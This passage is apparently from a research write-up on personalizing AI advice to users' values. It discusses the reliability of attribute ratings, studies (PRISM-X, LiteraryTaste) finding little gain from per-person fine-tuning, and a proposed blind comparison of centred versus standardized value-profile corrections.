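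Participants' explanations of their choices were much more consistent. After each conversation, they rated how much each attribute had mattered, and these ratings correlated at .55 to .76 between halves. The correlations fell to between .29 and .54 when the researchers looked only at how each person rated the attributes relative to one another. A stable habit of giving high or low ratings would produce such a drop, and so would a real tendency to care more or less about everything.

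Two other studies that Chen and colleagues describe also found little benefit from personal data. For PRISM-X (2026), Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later. Fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than fine-tuning it on everyone's. In LiteraryTaste (2025), 60 readers each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts, and their stated reading preferences were of limited use in predicting their choices.

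Response styles may have contributed to these weak results, but they can't be the main explanation for PRISM-X, which used people's preferences among responses rather than a values questionnaire. Too little data per person, preferences that change with the topic, and responses that are too similar could all limit the benefit of personalization. In addition, PRISM's importance ratings are about qualities of an AI's writing, and someone who wants factual answers may put either benevolence or power first. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a PVQ profile predicts which advice a person would choose.

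To test the corrections themselves, researchers would need to keep everything else the same. They could show each user two replies to the same dilemma, one written from a centred profile and one from a standardized profile, and ask which suits them better without saying which is which. The replies would need to be equally long because people strongly favour longer ones. If users preferred one version 55 percent of the time, researchers would need about 800 independent choices to detect this reliably. People with nearly flat scores would be the most informative participants, because standardizing changes their profiles most and some of them are like M and others like W.
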